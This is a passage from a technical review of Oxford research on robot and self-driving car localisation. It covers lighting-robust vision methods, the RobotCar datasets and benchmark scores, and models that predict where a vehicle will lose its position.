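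The shadow largely disappears from the transformed image, exposing the corners and markings underneath. Maddern, Stewart and colleagues tested the method on images that an autonomous car collected over 24 hours. In *Shady Dealings* (2014), McManus, Churchill and colleagues ran two localisers in parallel, one on the original images and one on the transformed ones, so the car could still use the originals when they were better.

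Street lamps and headlights are not black bodies, and Linegar points out that the model does not hold at night. The model also corrects only for changes in lighting. Snow or a wet road changes the surface itself, and no choice of α can cancel that.

### Landmarks trained for one place

Linegar's own remedy was to replace small features with larger ones, such as a signpost, a roofline or a distinctive shopfront. He published the method with Newman and Churchill in *Made to Measure* (2016) and explained it in detail in his thesis. McManus had already trained landmarks for particular places, but his method required many visits to each place and GPS to align the images, while Linegar's required one drive with a stereo camera.

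For each place, the training software lays a grid over one image and treats the patch in each cell as a candidate landmark. It trains a small classifier to distinguish that patch from the rest of the image, then looks for the patch in other images taken within a metre. If the patch is a good landmark, the detections will match a single position in three dimensions. A patch of plain tarmac fails this test because its classifier responds to a different piece of road each time.

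The software retrains the surviving detectors on all their sightings and on darkened, lightened or blurred copies of the images. Finally, it runs them on images from up to five metres away and removes any that respond to the wrong object. A detector trained on a blue door, for example, is useless in a street with several blue doors. Between 100 and 300 detectors usually survive at each place, after about 15 seconds of computing on a 16-core machine.

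On a later drive, the car loads the detectors for the nearest place and finds where each one responds most strongly in the live image. It then calculates its position from these matches in the usual way. Over all pairs of drives, the share of the route with failures longer than 20 metres fell from 50.9 to 20.8 per cent. Linegar gives most prominence to a fall from 33.3 to 5.5 per cent, which applies only to daytime drives on maps made under cloud.

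The improvement was greatest when both drives took place under cloud, with failures falling from 29.7 to 1.8 per cent. The street looked almost the same on both drives. Linegar suggested that the point features failed there because the car was in a slightly different part of the lane, and that training each detector from several viewpoints solved this. Part of the gain is therefore probably unrelated to light or weather.

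The new method cut failures from about 90 to 40 per cent when the map was made at night and the drive took place by day. With a day map and a night drive, it did about as badly as the old method. Linegar thought that darkness might hide the clutter and leave only the most distinctive landmarks to train on. He advised making the map at night, though this is inconvenient for a car that already has a daytime map.

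### Translating night into day

In *Adversarial Training for Adverse Conditions* (2018), Porav, Maddern and Newman localised at night by converting the live image into an artificial daytime one and matching it to an ordinary daytime map. They trained one neural network to turn night images into daytime ones and another to do the reverse.

The first stage of training used unmatched day and night images, because nobody can photograph a street by day and night at once, with the same cars in it. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell real daytime images from artificial ones, and the translator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. This alone would let the translator produce any plausible daytime street, so the training also requires that translating an image to day and back to night reproduces the original.

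An image that looks right to a person may still lack the fine corners that a localiser needs. Porav and colleagues therefore compared the original and the reconstruction in colour, in how strongly a standard feature detector responded at each point, and in the descriptors at each point. The translator's training minimises:

total = 8 × colour difference + 2 × detector difference + 2 × descriptor difference + discriminator penalty

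They then fine-tuned the translator on a small set of day and night images taken from almost exactly the same position, comparing the detector responses and descriptors of the artificial images with those of the real ones.

With unmodified night images, the car localised for 19.5 per cent of the distance. A translator trained on colour alone raised this to only 25 per cent. Adding the detector and descriptor terms raised it to 51 per cent, and fine-tuning raised it to 60 per cent. Preserving features helped the localiser much more than realistic colour did. Without fine-tuning, the method also roughly doubled the share of the distance localised at dawn, in sun and in rain.

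Positions from unmodified night images had a root mean square error (a kind of average that weights large errors heavily) of 12.7 metres compared with accurate GPS, so the localiser had apparently accepted many positions that were badly wrong. Similarly, in snow the car localised over 94.6 per cent of the distance without any translation, but with an error of 9 metres. Translation and fine-tuning reduced the night error to 2 metres, which is still more than half a lane.

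The networks were trained on a whole daytime drive and about a fifth of the drive in the other condition, then tested on the remaining four-fifths. Because the night training and test images came from the same drive, the results do not show how well the method would work on a different night, or in rain after dark. Each condition needed its own pair of networks. Translation ran at only one to three images a second on a powerful graphics processor, so the car would have to rely on odometry between translated images. Translating the stored map into night images in advance would avoid the delay, but the published figures are for translating the live image.

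*Robust lifelong visual navigation and mapping* (2018), an Oxford doctoral thesis, describes a method that localises without matching features or generating new images. It slides the whole live image over a dense map until the brightness of one best predicts the brightness of the other. The two need not be equal, so a pale wall that has turned dark still matches if similar walls have also turned dark. The method ran eight to ten times a second on graphics processors, and its tests included more than 100 kilometres of real driving.

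### Keeping several laser maps

Darkness is less of a problem for a laser scanner, but buildings, hedges and parked cars still change. Maddern and colleagues therefore matched laser strips like Baldwin's against several stored drives instead of a single survey. They mounted one scanner on the RobotCar's rear bumper and used wheel sensors to measure the car's movement. The software used an imprecise GPS position to select the relevant stored drives.

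The software assembles the last ten seconds of scans into a strip and draws it from above, as an image of height and reflectance. It compares this image with each stored drive at 16 offsets along the map, 16 across it and 16 in heading. It estimates uncertainty from how sharply the match worsens away from the best position. It then combines the results from all the relevant drives, and saves a new experience if the uncertainty is still above a set limit.

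The group drove a route of about 8 kilometres through central Oxford six times between July 2013 and August 2014. The system saved all of the first drive, 38 per cent of the second, and less of each later drive, down to 1.09 per cent of the sixth. On the last drive, the error was 0.38 metres along the road, 0.07 metres across it and 0.43 degrees in heading. The error along the road is larger because a kerb or a long wall looks the same a little further on.

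Maddern and colleagues also checked whether the system's predicted uncertainty matched its actual errors, which the Begbroke camera trial had not done. They divided each squared error by the squared error that the system had predicted. For a position with three components (along, across and heading), the average should be 3 if the predictions are right, and higher if the system is overconfident. It was 1.13 on the final drive, so the system overestimated its errors. For a car that must decide when to hand back control, this is safer than underestimating them.

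Six drives are few, however, and none took place between seven in the evening and five in the morning.

### Combining the camera methods

Linegar combined several of these remedies in Dub4, a camera system of comparable accuracy. Dub4 extracts two kinds of point feature from both the ordinary image and the illumination-invariant one, and also runs the place-specific detectors. It uses path memory to choose which experiences to try, and calculates position from all the matches together.

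The combination works because the larger landmarks are mostly matched correctly in difficult light and give a rough position, which makes it possible to identify the wrong point matches. Most point matches are wrong in these conditions, but the few correct ones are precise and are then used to refine the position.

Linegar made maps from 15 drives of the RobotCar's 10-kilometre route and localised the other 85 drives in them, repeating the test with three different maps. The probability of the car travelling more than 20 metres without a localisation was 0.37 per cent, and the longest gap was 133 metres. On nine drives with a carefully aligned reference, the error was 0.27 metres along the road and 0.19 metres across it. Linegar acknowledged that he could not fully establish how accurate the reference was.

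On a forest route at Cornbury Park, he stored two drives, roughly one for winter and one for summer, and the probability of a gap of more than 20 metres was 0.09 per cent. This test was much smaller, and its conditions varied less. The city maps held 15 drives each, so their low failure rate does not show that Dub4 could localise at night from a single daytime drive.

### What each method needs in advance

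The choice between these methods depends on what an operator can collect before the car has to work.

| Method | Driving needed first | Other preparation | Equipment beyond a stereo camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path memory | Repeated drives in varied conditions | None; the paths accumulate in use | None |
| Fleet sharing | Drives by several cars | Merging maps between drives | Central server |
| Illumination-invariant images | One drive | One number from the camera's specification | None, if the camera is colour |
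| Place-specific landmarks | One drive, preferably under cloud or at night | Offline training for every place | None |
| Image translation | A daytime drive and part of a drive in each other condition | Training two networks per condition, with some closely aligned images | Powerful graphics processor |
| Laser experiences | One drive, then more as the street changes | None | Laser scanner, wheel sensors, basic GPS and a graphics processor |

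Illumination-invariant images and place-specific landmarks have a clear advantage for a new service that must start within days. Image translation requires a sample of driving in the very conditions that are hard to map, although that sample is a fifth of a drive, much less than a full set of experiences. Path memory suits a delivery van or shuttle that repeats the same route for months.

General pretrained image features would remove most of this preparation, because they come from a neural network that has already learned from a very large and varied collection of images and needs no further training for a new street. Localisation research has moved towards learned features since the Oxford work, and they are the natural replacement for detectors trained place by place or a translator trained for each type of weather. The Oxford experiments date from 2018 or earlier and did not compare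 the two approaches, so they do not show how much pretrained features would narrow the gap between day and night.

Linegar argued that even with features unaffected by light, weather and season, a localiser would need new experiences when the structure of a street changed. Its map would grow more slowly, but a busy city would still produce more experiences than a car could search at once, so the software would still have to choose among them.

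## The Oxford RobotCar Dataset

To compare localisation methods fairly, researchers need to run them on the same recordings of the same streets in different conditions. The group made such recordings with the RobotCar and released them as the Oxford RobotCar Dataset. The *International Journal of Robotics Research* published the peer-reviewed description, *1 year, 1000 km*, online in November 2016.

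### One route, a hundred times

Between 6 May 2014 and 13 December 2015, members of the group drove the RobotCar along a 10-kilometre route through central Oxford more than 100 times, recording 1,010 kilometres in all. Maddern and colleagues give the average as two drives a week, which would fit 100 drives in a single year, but over these 19 months the average is about five a month. A person steered throughout, with the self-driving functions off.

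Other driving datasets of the time covered more places but revisited few of them. KITTI, the best known, came from five days of driving in good conditions, and Cityscapes covered many locations without revisiting them at different times. That variety suits a pedestrian detector, which needs examples of many people in many streets. A localiser needs at least two visits to the same street, one to make the map and one to test the localiser. Repeating a route also keeps the place constant while the conditions vary, so if a method works at a junction under cloud and fails there in snow, the junction itself is not the cause unless construction has altered it in the meantime.

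Roadworks forced detours, and in late 2014 contractors began turning one junction with traffic lights into a roundabout. The team timed its drives to cover direct sun, light and heavy rain, snow, dawn, dusk and night, as well as different levels of traffic. They labelled each drive with its conditions, including roadworks and poor GPS reception, so that users can download only the snowy drives, for example. Each label covers a whole drive, so one labelled "rain" may include dry stretches.

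### What the car recorded

The stereo camera took 16 sets of images a second, and the fisheye cameras, which faced left, right and backwards, each took about 11 images a second. The six cameras, counting each lens of the stereo camera separately, produced 19.6 million images.

Two of the lasers, one at the front and one at the rear, each measured a flat slice of the street 50 times a second. At 30 miles an hour the slices are about 27 centimetres apart, and software can combine them into a three-dimensional model of the street, given the car's motion between them. Including the readings from the obstacle laser and the GPS and inertial unit, the collection came to 23 terabytes.

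The team saved the raw output of every sensor and released the camera images without lossy compression or conversion to colour. Maddern and colleagues explained that such processing alters brightness and colour, and that some methods depend on the exact values. They gave the illumination-invariant images described earlier as an example.

Before each traversal, someone wiped the camera lenses and laser windows with a microfibre cloth, so the dataset has raindrops on the lens but little of the grime that a working taxi would pick up over a winter week. Grime often degrades camera images. The sensors may also have shifted slightly on the car over 19 months. Maddern and colleagues published their best estimate of each sensor's position but could not guarantee that it was exact for any particular drive.

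### Why the GPS data could not settle the matter

Measuring a localiser's error requires a record of the car's true position, called "ground truth", that is considerably more accurate than the localiser's own estimates. The inertial sensors in the RobotCar's GPS unit maintained the position estimate when buildings blocked the satellites, but they drifted.

GPS reception was good on most drives, but in some places it was poor enough for the position estimate to drift. Occasionally, a loss of signal caused large errors over much of the route. When the signal returned, the estimate could jump, leaving a break in any three-dimensional model built from it. Maddern and colleagues advised against using these positions, or the visual odometry released with them, as ground truth, especially for comparing drives many months apart. The paper gave the vehicle's roll, pitch and yaw in degrees, but the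 Oxford RobotCar Dataset documentation later corrected the unit to radians.

In 2020 the group measured these errors on one drive by comparing it with a better reference. GPS alone had a typical error of 8.7 metres, most of it in height. GPS combined with the inertial sensors was out by 7.1 metres, or about 1.6 metres if height is ignored, and its heading was out by 2.45 degrees. A heading error of that size misplaces a kerb 20 metres ahead by 86 centimetres. Neither set of positions is good enough to tell a localiser accurate to 20 centimetres from one accurate to a metre.

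### The 2020 reference positions

*Real-time Kinematic Ground Truth for the Oxford RobotCar Dataset* (Maddern, Pascoe and colleagues, 2020) provided the better reference. A GPS receiver fixed at a precisely surveyed spot can calculate its position error at any moment. Another receiver a few kilometres away has nearly the same error, because the signals reach it through much the same air, so software can subtract most of that error. Ordnance Survey, the British mapping agency, runs a fixed receiver at Kidlington, 8.2 kilometres from central Oxford, and keeps its recordings.

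The team combined the station's recordings with the car's raw satellite and inertial data, which the team had kept since the original drives but never released. The software then calculated the car's position and orientation ten times per second of driving. The Kidlington station did not move throughout the period, so positions from June and January drives are measured relative to the same fixed point.

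Maddern and colleagues called the result "centimetre-accurate", which is generous. They estimated that the error was typically under 15 centimetres horizontally, under 25 centimetres in height and about a tenth of a degree in heading, but did not check these figures against an independent survey. *4Seasons* (2023), which introduced a rival dataset, also describes the RobotCar ground truth as falling short of centimetre accuracy. The reference is good enough to expose errors of half a metre or more, but less useful for ranking methods that differ by 10 centimetres.

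The release covered 72 traversals and about 650 kilometres. The team withheld the drives that another benchmark, RobotCar Seasons, used for testing, so that the correct answers would not be public. The paper gives the number of withheld drives as seven but lists eight, and eight agrees with its total of 80 processed drives.

The group also planned to use the held-back drives for its own public benchmark, where researchers could submit results and compare scores. Maddern and colleagues hoped in 2016 to offer one "in the near future", and used the same phrase in 2020. In July 2026 the Oxford RobotCar Dataset website still described the benchmark as planned, and it seems never to have opened. The site also carried a notice about delays in handling download requests, so the group was still distributing the data. The licence covers non-commercial academic use, and companies have to ask for separate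 terms.

### Adding radar

In January 2019 the group drove the same route 32 more times with a spinning radar at the centre of the car and two new 3D laser scanners. *The Oxford Radar RobotCar Dataset* (Barnes, Gadd and colleagues, 2019) contains 280 kilometres of this driving, with about 240,000 radar scans.

The radar continuously transmits radio waves while changing their frequency. An echo returns at the frequency the radar was sending a moment earlier, and the difference between that and the current frequency gives the distance to the object. The waves are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than those of visible light, so fog and dust affect them much less.

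The radar measured distance in steps of 4.4 centimetres out to 163 metres, but its beam was 1.8 degrees wide. At 50 metres the beam is 1.6 metres across, so two neighbouring signposts can appear as one. The radar turned four times a second, so at 30 miles an hour the car moved more than 3 metres during each turn, and software has to allow for that movement.

The radar drives lack the corrected satellite positions of the 2020 release. Barnes and colleagues estimated the car's path by combining visual odometry, place matches from FAB-MAP, and the ordinary GPS and inertial data from all 32 drives. They called this the best available estimate of the radar's motion. But visual odometry and FAB-MAP both rely on cameras, so the reference is likely to be weakest in the conditions meant to show radar's advantage.

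*Radar Odometry for Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2023), a survey, found that researchers use the radar dataset more than any other to compare methods of estimating motion from radar. It also judged that the dataset, which was recorded in a single January, has too little seasonal variety, snow and fog. Barnes and colleagues recommended radar partly because it resists snow and fog, but their data can test that claim only weakly. Toronto's Boreas dataset, which spans several seasons, and Edinburgh's RADIATE, which concentrates on winter weather, are better suited to testing it. Researchers still use the Oxford radar drives, and *VVLoc* (2026) tested a vehicle localisation method on them.

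### RobotCar Seasons and its scoring

The group's planned public comparison took place elsewhere, in *Benchmarking 6DOF Outdoor Visual Localization in Changing Conditions* (Toft, Sattler and colleagues, 2017), which Maddern co-authored. The paper turned ten of the RobotCar drives into a test called RobotCar Seasons.

The map was built from one overcast drive in November and consists of 49 separate models, each covering about 100 metres of road. The test images come from nine other drives, made at dawn, at dusk, in sun, in rain, in snow, on overcast days in summer and winter, on a dry night and on a wet one. The three fisheye cameras took 11,934 test images at 3,978 positions.

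Toft and colleagues used laser scans to find the true positions of the test images. The usual method, matching each image to the map, works only for images that match easily, so the hard ones drop out of the test. For each stretch and each condition, they built a three-dimensional model from laser scans and fitted it to the laser model from the map drive. They adjusted many of the fits by hand where buildings or road layouts had changed. The fitted models typically agreed to within 10 centimetres and half a degree.

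For each test image, a method must estimate where the camera was and which way it pointed. The position error is the straight-line distance between the estimated and true positions. The angle error is the smallest single turn that would bring the estimated orientation into line with the true one. If R is the 3 × 3 matrix that describes the camera's orientation, the angle error α satisfies:

2 cos α = trace(R_true⁻¹ × R_estimated) − 1

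The trace is the sum of the matrix's diagonal entries. If the only error is a heading that is off by 3 degrees, the diagonal holds cos 3°, cos 3° and 1, so the right-hand side is 2 cos 3° and the formula correctly gives 3 degrees.

The score is the percentage of test images that a method places within each of three limits: 0.25 metres and 2 degrees, 0.5 metres and 5 degrees, and 5 metres and 10 degrees. An estimate must meet both parts of a limit, so one that is 20 centimetres and 6 degrees out counts only towards the third. That limit is very loose for driving, since 5 metres is wider than a traffic lane.

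### Day and night, then and since

The table gives each method's scores under the three limits, strictest first. The 2017 scores come from Toft and colleagues, and the 2024 scores come from *Learning to Produce Semi-dense Correspondences for Visual Localization*, which introduced DeViLoc.

| Method | Tested | Day (%) | Night (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active Search | 2017 | 35.6 / 67.9 / 90.4 | 0.9 / 2.1 / 4.3 |
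| City-Scale Localization | 2017 | 45.3 / 73.5 / 90.1 | 0.6 / 2.6 / 7.2 |
| Active Search on image sequences | 2017 | 46.7 / 80.1 / 97.0 | 5.8 / 21.0 / 43.1 |
| Active Search | 2024 | 50.9 / 80.2 / 96.6 | 6.9 / 15.6 / 31.7 |
| HLoc with PixLoc | 2024 | 56.9 / 82.0 / 98.1 | 34.9 / 67.7 / 89.5 |
| DeViLoc | 2024 | 56.9 / 81.8 / 98.0 | 31.3 / 68.9 / 92.4 |

Active Search and City-Scale Localization match hand-designed point features against 3D points in the map, much as the Oxford localiser does. In 2017 they located about 90 per cent of daytime images to within 5 metres, but fewer than 10 per cent of night images. FAB-MAP, which only finds the most similar map image, located no night images that accurately. Active Search's worst daytime results were in bright sun, when glare overexposed the images and it located 69 per cent to within 5 metres.

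Rain at night did slightly less harm than a dry night. Toft and colleagues attribute this to the cameras' automatic exposure, which was longer on the dry night and blurred the images as the car moved. A different camera might therefore give the opposite result.

Matching a sequence of images raised the best night figure to 43.1 per cent, but that test used the true movement between images. With the researchers' own visual odometry, the figure fell to 22.9 per cent.

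By 2024 the loosest limit had become easy by day, and the best methods met it for about nine night images in ten. HLoc finds similar map images, then compares them in detail, using neural networks to extract and match features, and PixLoc refines the result. DeViLoc was trained on outdoor photographs from many places and used without retraining for Oxford. These results suggest that general pretrained features can close most of the gap between day and night at 5 metres. At 25 centimetres, the best night score is still only 35 per cent, compared with 57 by day. *Long-Term Invariant Local Features via Implicit Cross-Domain Correspondences* (2023) reports a similar pattern on a revised version of the test, with a large gain over earlier learned features at night and a marginal one by day.

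Some of the apparent progress did not come from better methods. Active Search rose from 4.3 to 31.7 per cent at night between the two sets of tests, so either the software or the test must have changed. The fairest measure of the improvement from learned features is the difference within the 2024 results, between 31.7 and 92.4 per cent at the loosest limit. Four of the methods in the 2024 comparison scored between 56.7 and 56.9 per cent by day at the strictest limit. Three of them share most of their software, but such a narrow spread may also mean that small errors in the reference positions or the camera calibration now limit the scores.

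The 2024 scores appear to be the best published as of 2026, though some recent work tests on other datasets. Nguyen, Fontan and colleagues (2024), in *FUSELOC*, still scored their method through the website that hosts RobotCar Seasons. *ImLoc* (2026) used other collections, including the Aachen Day-Night images from the same website and the newer Oxford Day & Night, recorded from a wearer's viewpoint. The original RobotCar drives are still in use. *Topometric Autonomous Vehicle Localization by Combining Visual Embeddings and Feed-Forward 3D Models* (2026) included them among its three test datasets, on which an earlier appearance-based method had an average position error of 4.9 metres.

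RobotCar Seasons also differs from the plastic map in using a single overcast drive as its map, so it measures how well a method copes with an unfamiliar appearance. A stored night drive would make the task easier, but the benchmark does not measure that benefit.

### What one route can show about safety

If a localiser loses its position in the dataset's snow images of a street it has mapped, this shows, without further driving, that it can fail in snow. The dataset also allows fair comparisons, because two methods can run on exactly the same images.

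Success is harder to interpret. Suppose a method ran through all 1,010 kilometres without failing once. Even if every kilometre counted as a separate trial, the usual 95 per cent confidence limit would still allow about one failure every 340 kilometres, a distance that a taxi may cover in two or three days. The kilometres are far from separate, since the car drove the same ten repeatedly. RobotCar Seasons has 2,634 night images, but they come from two drives a week apart in December 2014, both starting soon after six in the evening, so they sample the street lighting, traffic and camera settings of only two journeys.

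The team sought out unusual conditions, so an average over the dataset does not give the failure rate a car would have in service. Night images make up 22 per cent of RobotCar Seasons. A method that failed on 1 per cent of day images and 30 per cent of night images would fail on 7.4 per cent of the test images, but on only about 2.5 per cent of images from a car that did 5 per cent of its driving at night. An operator therefore needs separate results for each condition and an estimate of how often each one occurs.

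Results also depend on the city. Toft and colleagues found that daytime weather and seasons had little effect on scores in Oxford because most images show building fronts, which change little over the year. They ran the same tests on drives around Pittsburgh, where the map was recorded on a sunny April day before the trees were in leaf. Active Search placed 65 per cent of the urban images within 5 metres, 30 per cent of the suburban ones and 21 per cent of those from a park. It did worst where trees and bushes filled the view. A good result on the Oxford route is therefore weak evidence of how a method would perform on a country lane, and weaker still for a car with a different camera or mounting.

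Replaying a recording also does not show the consequences of mistakes. A person drove every traversal, so the next image always shows the view from a sensible position in the lane. A self-driving car that acted on a wrong position estimate would steer off course, its cameras would then see the street from an angle missing from the map, and one error could lead to a worse one.

Finally, the labels describe the weather and the road but don't mark when perception failed. Researchers can find localisation failures by running a localiser on the images and comparing its position estimates with the 2020 reference positions. Each large disagreement is a failure with a known place, time and weather label. The percentages in RobotCar Seasons lose some of this information because they count an image placed 40 metres from its true position the same as one for which the method returns no position. The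 40-metre error is much worse for a car that has to determine whether to rely on its estimated position.

The satellite data show where the car was on a given evening, but not whether a dark shape by the kerb was a cyclist. Someone would have to label the objects in the images before a researcher could count an object detector's errors.

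## Predicting where a vehicle will lose its position

The lost test in the plastic map detects a failure only after it has happened, when the vehicle may already be halfway round a parked van with only odometry to guide it back. An earlier warning would be more useful because the software could still choose another route. Between 2015 and 2019 the group published two methods for predicting where a vehicle will fail to localise by camera, and one for checking, scan by scan, whether a radar-based estimate of the vehicle's motion is wrong.

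### Leaving the taught path

Both camera methods use teach and repeat, in which a person drives a robot along a route once and the robot then follows the recording by itself. During the teaching drive, the software saves a set of landmarks, called a keyframe, at regular intervals. On later drives, the localiser matches the live image to a nearby keyframe and calculates how far the robot is from the recorded path. Like the plastic map, the recording needs no global coordinates. Furgale and Barfoot used teach and repeat with a stereo camera to retrace 32 kilometres of outdoor driving. Others have since built versions with lidar, sonar and radar, according to *Degeneracy-Resilient Teach and Repeat for Geometrically Challenging Environments Using FMCW Lidar* (2026).

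Some robots of this kind do not calculate a position at all. *Navigation without localisation* (2017) proves that a robot can stay near a taught route by measuring distance with odometry and using its camera only to correct its heading. This works even when the light is too difficult for reliable feature matching, and it suits a robot that never leaves the path. But a robot may have to leave the path to get round an obstacle, or may choose to leave it to save energy or get a better view. In a test reported in *Robust Visual Teach-and-Repeat Navigation with Flexible Topo-metric Graph Map Representation* (2025), an earlier system stopped in front of an obstacle on its route because its image matching produced nothing the motion planner could use. The new system drove round the obstacle and rejoined the path.

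How far a robot can stray from its route before it loses its position depends on the surroundings. Furgale and Barfoot measured this distance at several places by moving the camera sideways by hand until localisation failed, then averaged the results into one figure for the whole route. That figure is likely to be too large in an alley and too small in a square. In *Know Your Limits*, Churchill and colleagues estimated the limit separately for each part of the route, and called the resulting corridor the localisation envelope.

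### Getting lost on purpose

The group taught a 110-metre route through central Oxford with a stereo camera. On a second pass, they left the route every metre or two on the straights, and at the start, middle and end of each corner. Each time they moved sideways until the localiser failed, then returned. They expected that a robot could eventually do this alone, since odometry is accurate enough over a few metres to bring it back to where the localiser works. They scored each point by the share of the keyframe's landmarks that the localiser matched.

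The corridor in which the localiser worked varied in width. Beside one wall, the localiser failed less than a metre from the path, because a small move sideways changed most of what the camera could see. In an open area, it still worked several metres from the path. Where a fence ran along one side and the other side was open, the corridor extended further on one side of the path than the other.

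The detours supply scores only along the lines that the camera travelled. To estimate the rest, Churchill and colleagues used Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known values at similar points and also calculates how uncertain each prediction is. They described each point by three numbers: its distance to the left or right of the path, its position along the path, and how sharply the path curves there. The similarity between two points is:

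similarity = (1 + √3 r) × exp(−√3 r)

Here r is the distance between the points after dividing the difference in each of the three numbers by a "length scale". A length scale of 1 metre for sideways distance means that a score is a good guide to points a few tens of centimetres to either side and a poor guide to points 3 metres away. The software chooses the length scales that make the recorded scores most probable. The predictions are then:

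predicted score = k K⁻¹ y

variance = σ² × (1 − k K⁻¹ kᵀ)

In these formulas, y is the list of recorded scores, K is the table of similarities between every two recorded points (with a small allowance for noise), k is the list of similarities between the new point and each recorded one, and σ² is the variance in the absence of any data. The predicted score is a weighted sum of the recorded scores. If no recorded point is similar to the new one, the weights shrink to zero, and so does the prediction. Churchill and colleagues chose this default so that the model predicts that the robot cannot localise in places for which there is no evidence.

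Suppose the score was 0.8 on the path and 0.1 at a point 2 metres to the right, and that the length scale is 1 metre. A point 1 metre to the right has a similarity of 0.48 to each recorded point, so the formula gives each a weight of 0.42 and the predicted score is 0.38. A point 2 metres to the left has a similarity of 0.14 to the point on the path and almost none to the other, so its predicted score is 0.11. That is nearly the same as the score recorded 2 metres to the right, but the uncertainty there is close to zero because the localiser has been tried there and did badly, while the uncertainty on the left is 99 per cent of what it would be with no data at all.

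### What a planner can do with the envelope

A route planner needs both the predicted score and its standard deviation. It could enter only ground where the score minus two standard deviations is above the limit. It would avoid both sides in the example above, but for different reasons, and a robot with time to spare could explore the left and add the result to the model. Near a wall, the planner could keep the robot close to the taught path or have it wait for an obstacle to move, while in a square it could let the robot move farther from the path.

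Churchill and colleagues described these uses but did not connect the model to a planner. They noted that some planners could already handle uncertain positions, but that localisation systems seldom gave them estimates of that uncertainty. *Learning Camera Performance Models for Active Multi-Camera Visual Teach and Repeat* (2021) later applied the idea of a learned performance model to robots with several cameras.

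To test the model, the team recorded 6,329 stereo frames on six more drives along the route, some close to the path and some deliberately straying from it. They counted a predicted score above 0.4 as a forecast of success and compared the forecasts with the localiser's actual results. Forecasts of success were right 95.5 per cent of the time, and the model forecast 99.3 per cent of the actual successes. It did worst on the third drive, when the team cut two of the three main corners and only 85.6 per cent of the forecasts of success were right. The model assumes that the robot always faces along the path, but cutting a corner pointed the camera at a different part of the street, so the robot got lost even though it was inside the predicted corridor.

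These percentages may be less impressive than they look. If the localiser had succeeded on 95 per cent of the frames, a model that always forecast success would have had a precision of 95 per cent and a recall of 100 per cent. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, would have been 97.4 per cent, the same as the Gaussian process's. The localiser probably failed on more than 5 per cent of the frames in the drives that strayed on purpose, but Churchill and colleagues did not publish the number of failures, so the gain over the trivial model is unknown.

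The test also treated the localiser's output as correct, so a wrong position given with high confidence counted as a success, as it had in the Begbroke trial.

None of the three inputs describes the light or the weather. If snow falls overnight, the model will predict the same score as the day before with the same confidence, since the variance depends on where the recorded points are and not on whether they are still relevant. Churchill and colleagues wanted ordinary repeat drives to keep refining the model. A drive in snow would add low scores at points where the earlier scores were high, and the model would treat the difference as noise and predict something in between. Its predictions would be too high in snow and too low on a clear day.

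### Routes that nobody has repeated

Sampling a 10-kilometre route like the RobotCar's with one detour every metre or two would take between 5,000 and 10,000 detours, and a car on a public road can't drive out of its lane to find the point where it gets lost. The results also don't apply to other routes, because one of the model's inputs is the position along that particular path.

Dequaire, Tong and colleagues (2016), in *Off the Beaten Track*, replaced that input with a description of what the camera saw. They reduced each keyframe to a list of visual words, as FAB-MAP does, using a vocabulary of 1,310 words. They left sideways distance and curvature unchanged. Two places with similar lists count as similar even on different routes, so scores from one route can predict the envelope of another that a person has driven only once.

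The data came from two routes in the University Parks in Oxford, about 100 metres (route A) and 70 metres (route B) long. A Clearpath Husky, a small four-wheeled robot, repeated each route seven times after the teaching drive, once on the path and six times offset by 0.25, 0.5 or 1 metre to either side. The number of landmarks matched ranged from five to more than 80, and the team used 25 as the threshold for success. Keyframes matched poorly when the picture had little contrast or when many of the landmarks were on clouds, which had moved by the next drive.

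| Model | Trained on | Tested on | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position along the path | Some repeats of route A | Other repeats of route A | 0.939 |
| Appearance | Some repeats of route A | Other repeats of route A | 0.949 |
| Appearance | Route A | Route B | 0.915 |
| Appearance | Route B | Route A | 0.799 |

On a route that the robot had already repeated, predictions based on appearance were as good as those based on position. On a new route, the result depended on the training data. Dequaire and colleagues attributed the low score in the last row to route B, which had less data and more changeable weather, in which the robot temporarily lost its position several times. They suspected that the model had learned to make pessimistic predictions.

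The F1 score of 0.915 on route B may be the more worrying result for a robot deciding whether to leave a path. F1 counts false predictions of success and failure equally, but only a false prediction of success gets the robot lost. The model was overconfident in several places on route B. On route A, where the score was lower, it was mostly underconfident, which is the safer kind of mistake.

The number of landmarks in a keyframe is a poor guide to which of them will last, and one section of route B shows how this led to the model's overconfidence. The keyframe contained 102 landmarks spread across the image, and the model predicted good localisation. By the time of the repeat drives, shadows had appeared and the grass had changed colour, and few of the landmarks matched. On route A, a dull, low-contrast keyframe had only about 42 landmarks, but most were on the skyline, and nearly all of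 them matched on every repeat.

Dequaire and colleagues said their main limitation was that the model uses only the image from the teaching drive and has no information about how the place will look later. If the same keyframe gives high scores in the morning and low ones in the afternoon, the model treats the difference as noise. They suggested learning separate models for different weather and times of day, similar to the plastic map. That would help with conditions the robot has already driven in, but not with new ones, such as a first snowfall.

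The method has some protection against unfamiliar places. If a keyframe's visual words are very different from those in training, it is not similar to any recorded point, so the predicted score falls towards zero and the uncertainty rises. The experiment hardly tested this, because both routes were in the same park and the list of visual words came from similar surroundings. No repeat drive strayed more than a metre, so the results also don't show whether the model can find the edge of a corridor several metres wide.

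The 2015 model requires a deliberate survey of the route the robot will use, whereas the 2016 model requires one drive along that route, plus repeat drives at several offsets somewhere that looks like it. The 2016 model is therefore far less work for a service that keeps adding routes.

Neither model examines the live image, because both make their predictions in advance. *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (2023) describes IV-SLAM, a system that does. It estimates how reliable different parts of the current image are and gives the unreliable parts less weight when it calculates the camera's position. On the KITTI recordings it did about as well as ORB-SLAM, a widely used system without such a check. On harder recordings it made smaller errors, although both systems failed on one of them because of severe motion blur. By checking the live image, a robot can respond to a shadow that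 was absent on the teaching drive, but only once it has reached the shadow.

### A warning from the radar match

The group's radar work made the same trade-off. Radar odometry estimates a vehicle's motion by matching each scan to the one taken a quarter of a second earlier. Oxford Robotics Institute's *Introspective Radar Odometry* describes two situations in which it fails. On a lane between tall hedges, the scan shows two parallel lines, which fix the vehicle's distance from each hedge but give little information about its progress along the lane. On rough ground, the vehicle may pitch upwards so that most of the features ahead vanish between one scan and the next, as happened on a track in Iceland. Before this paper, the group's software could detect a bad match only by comparing it with a second source of odometry.

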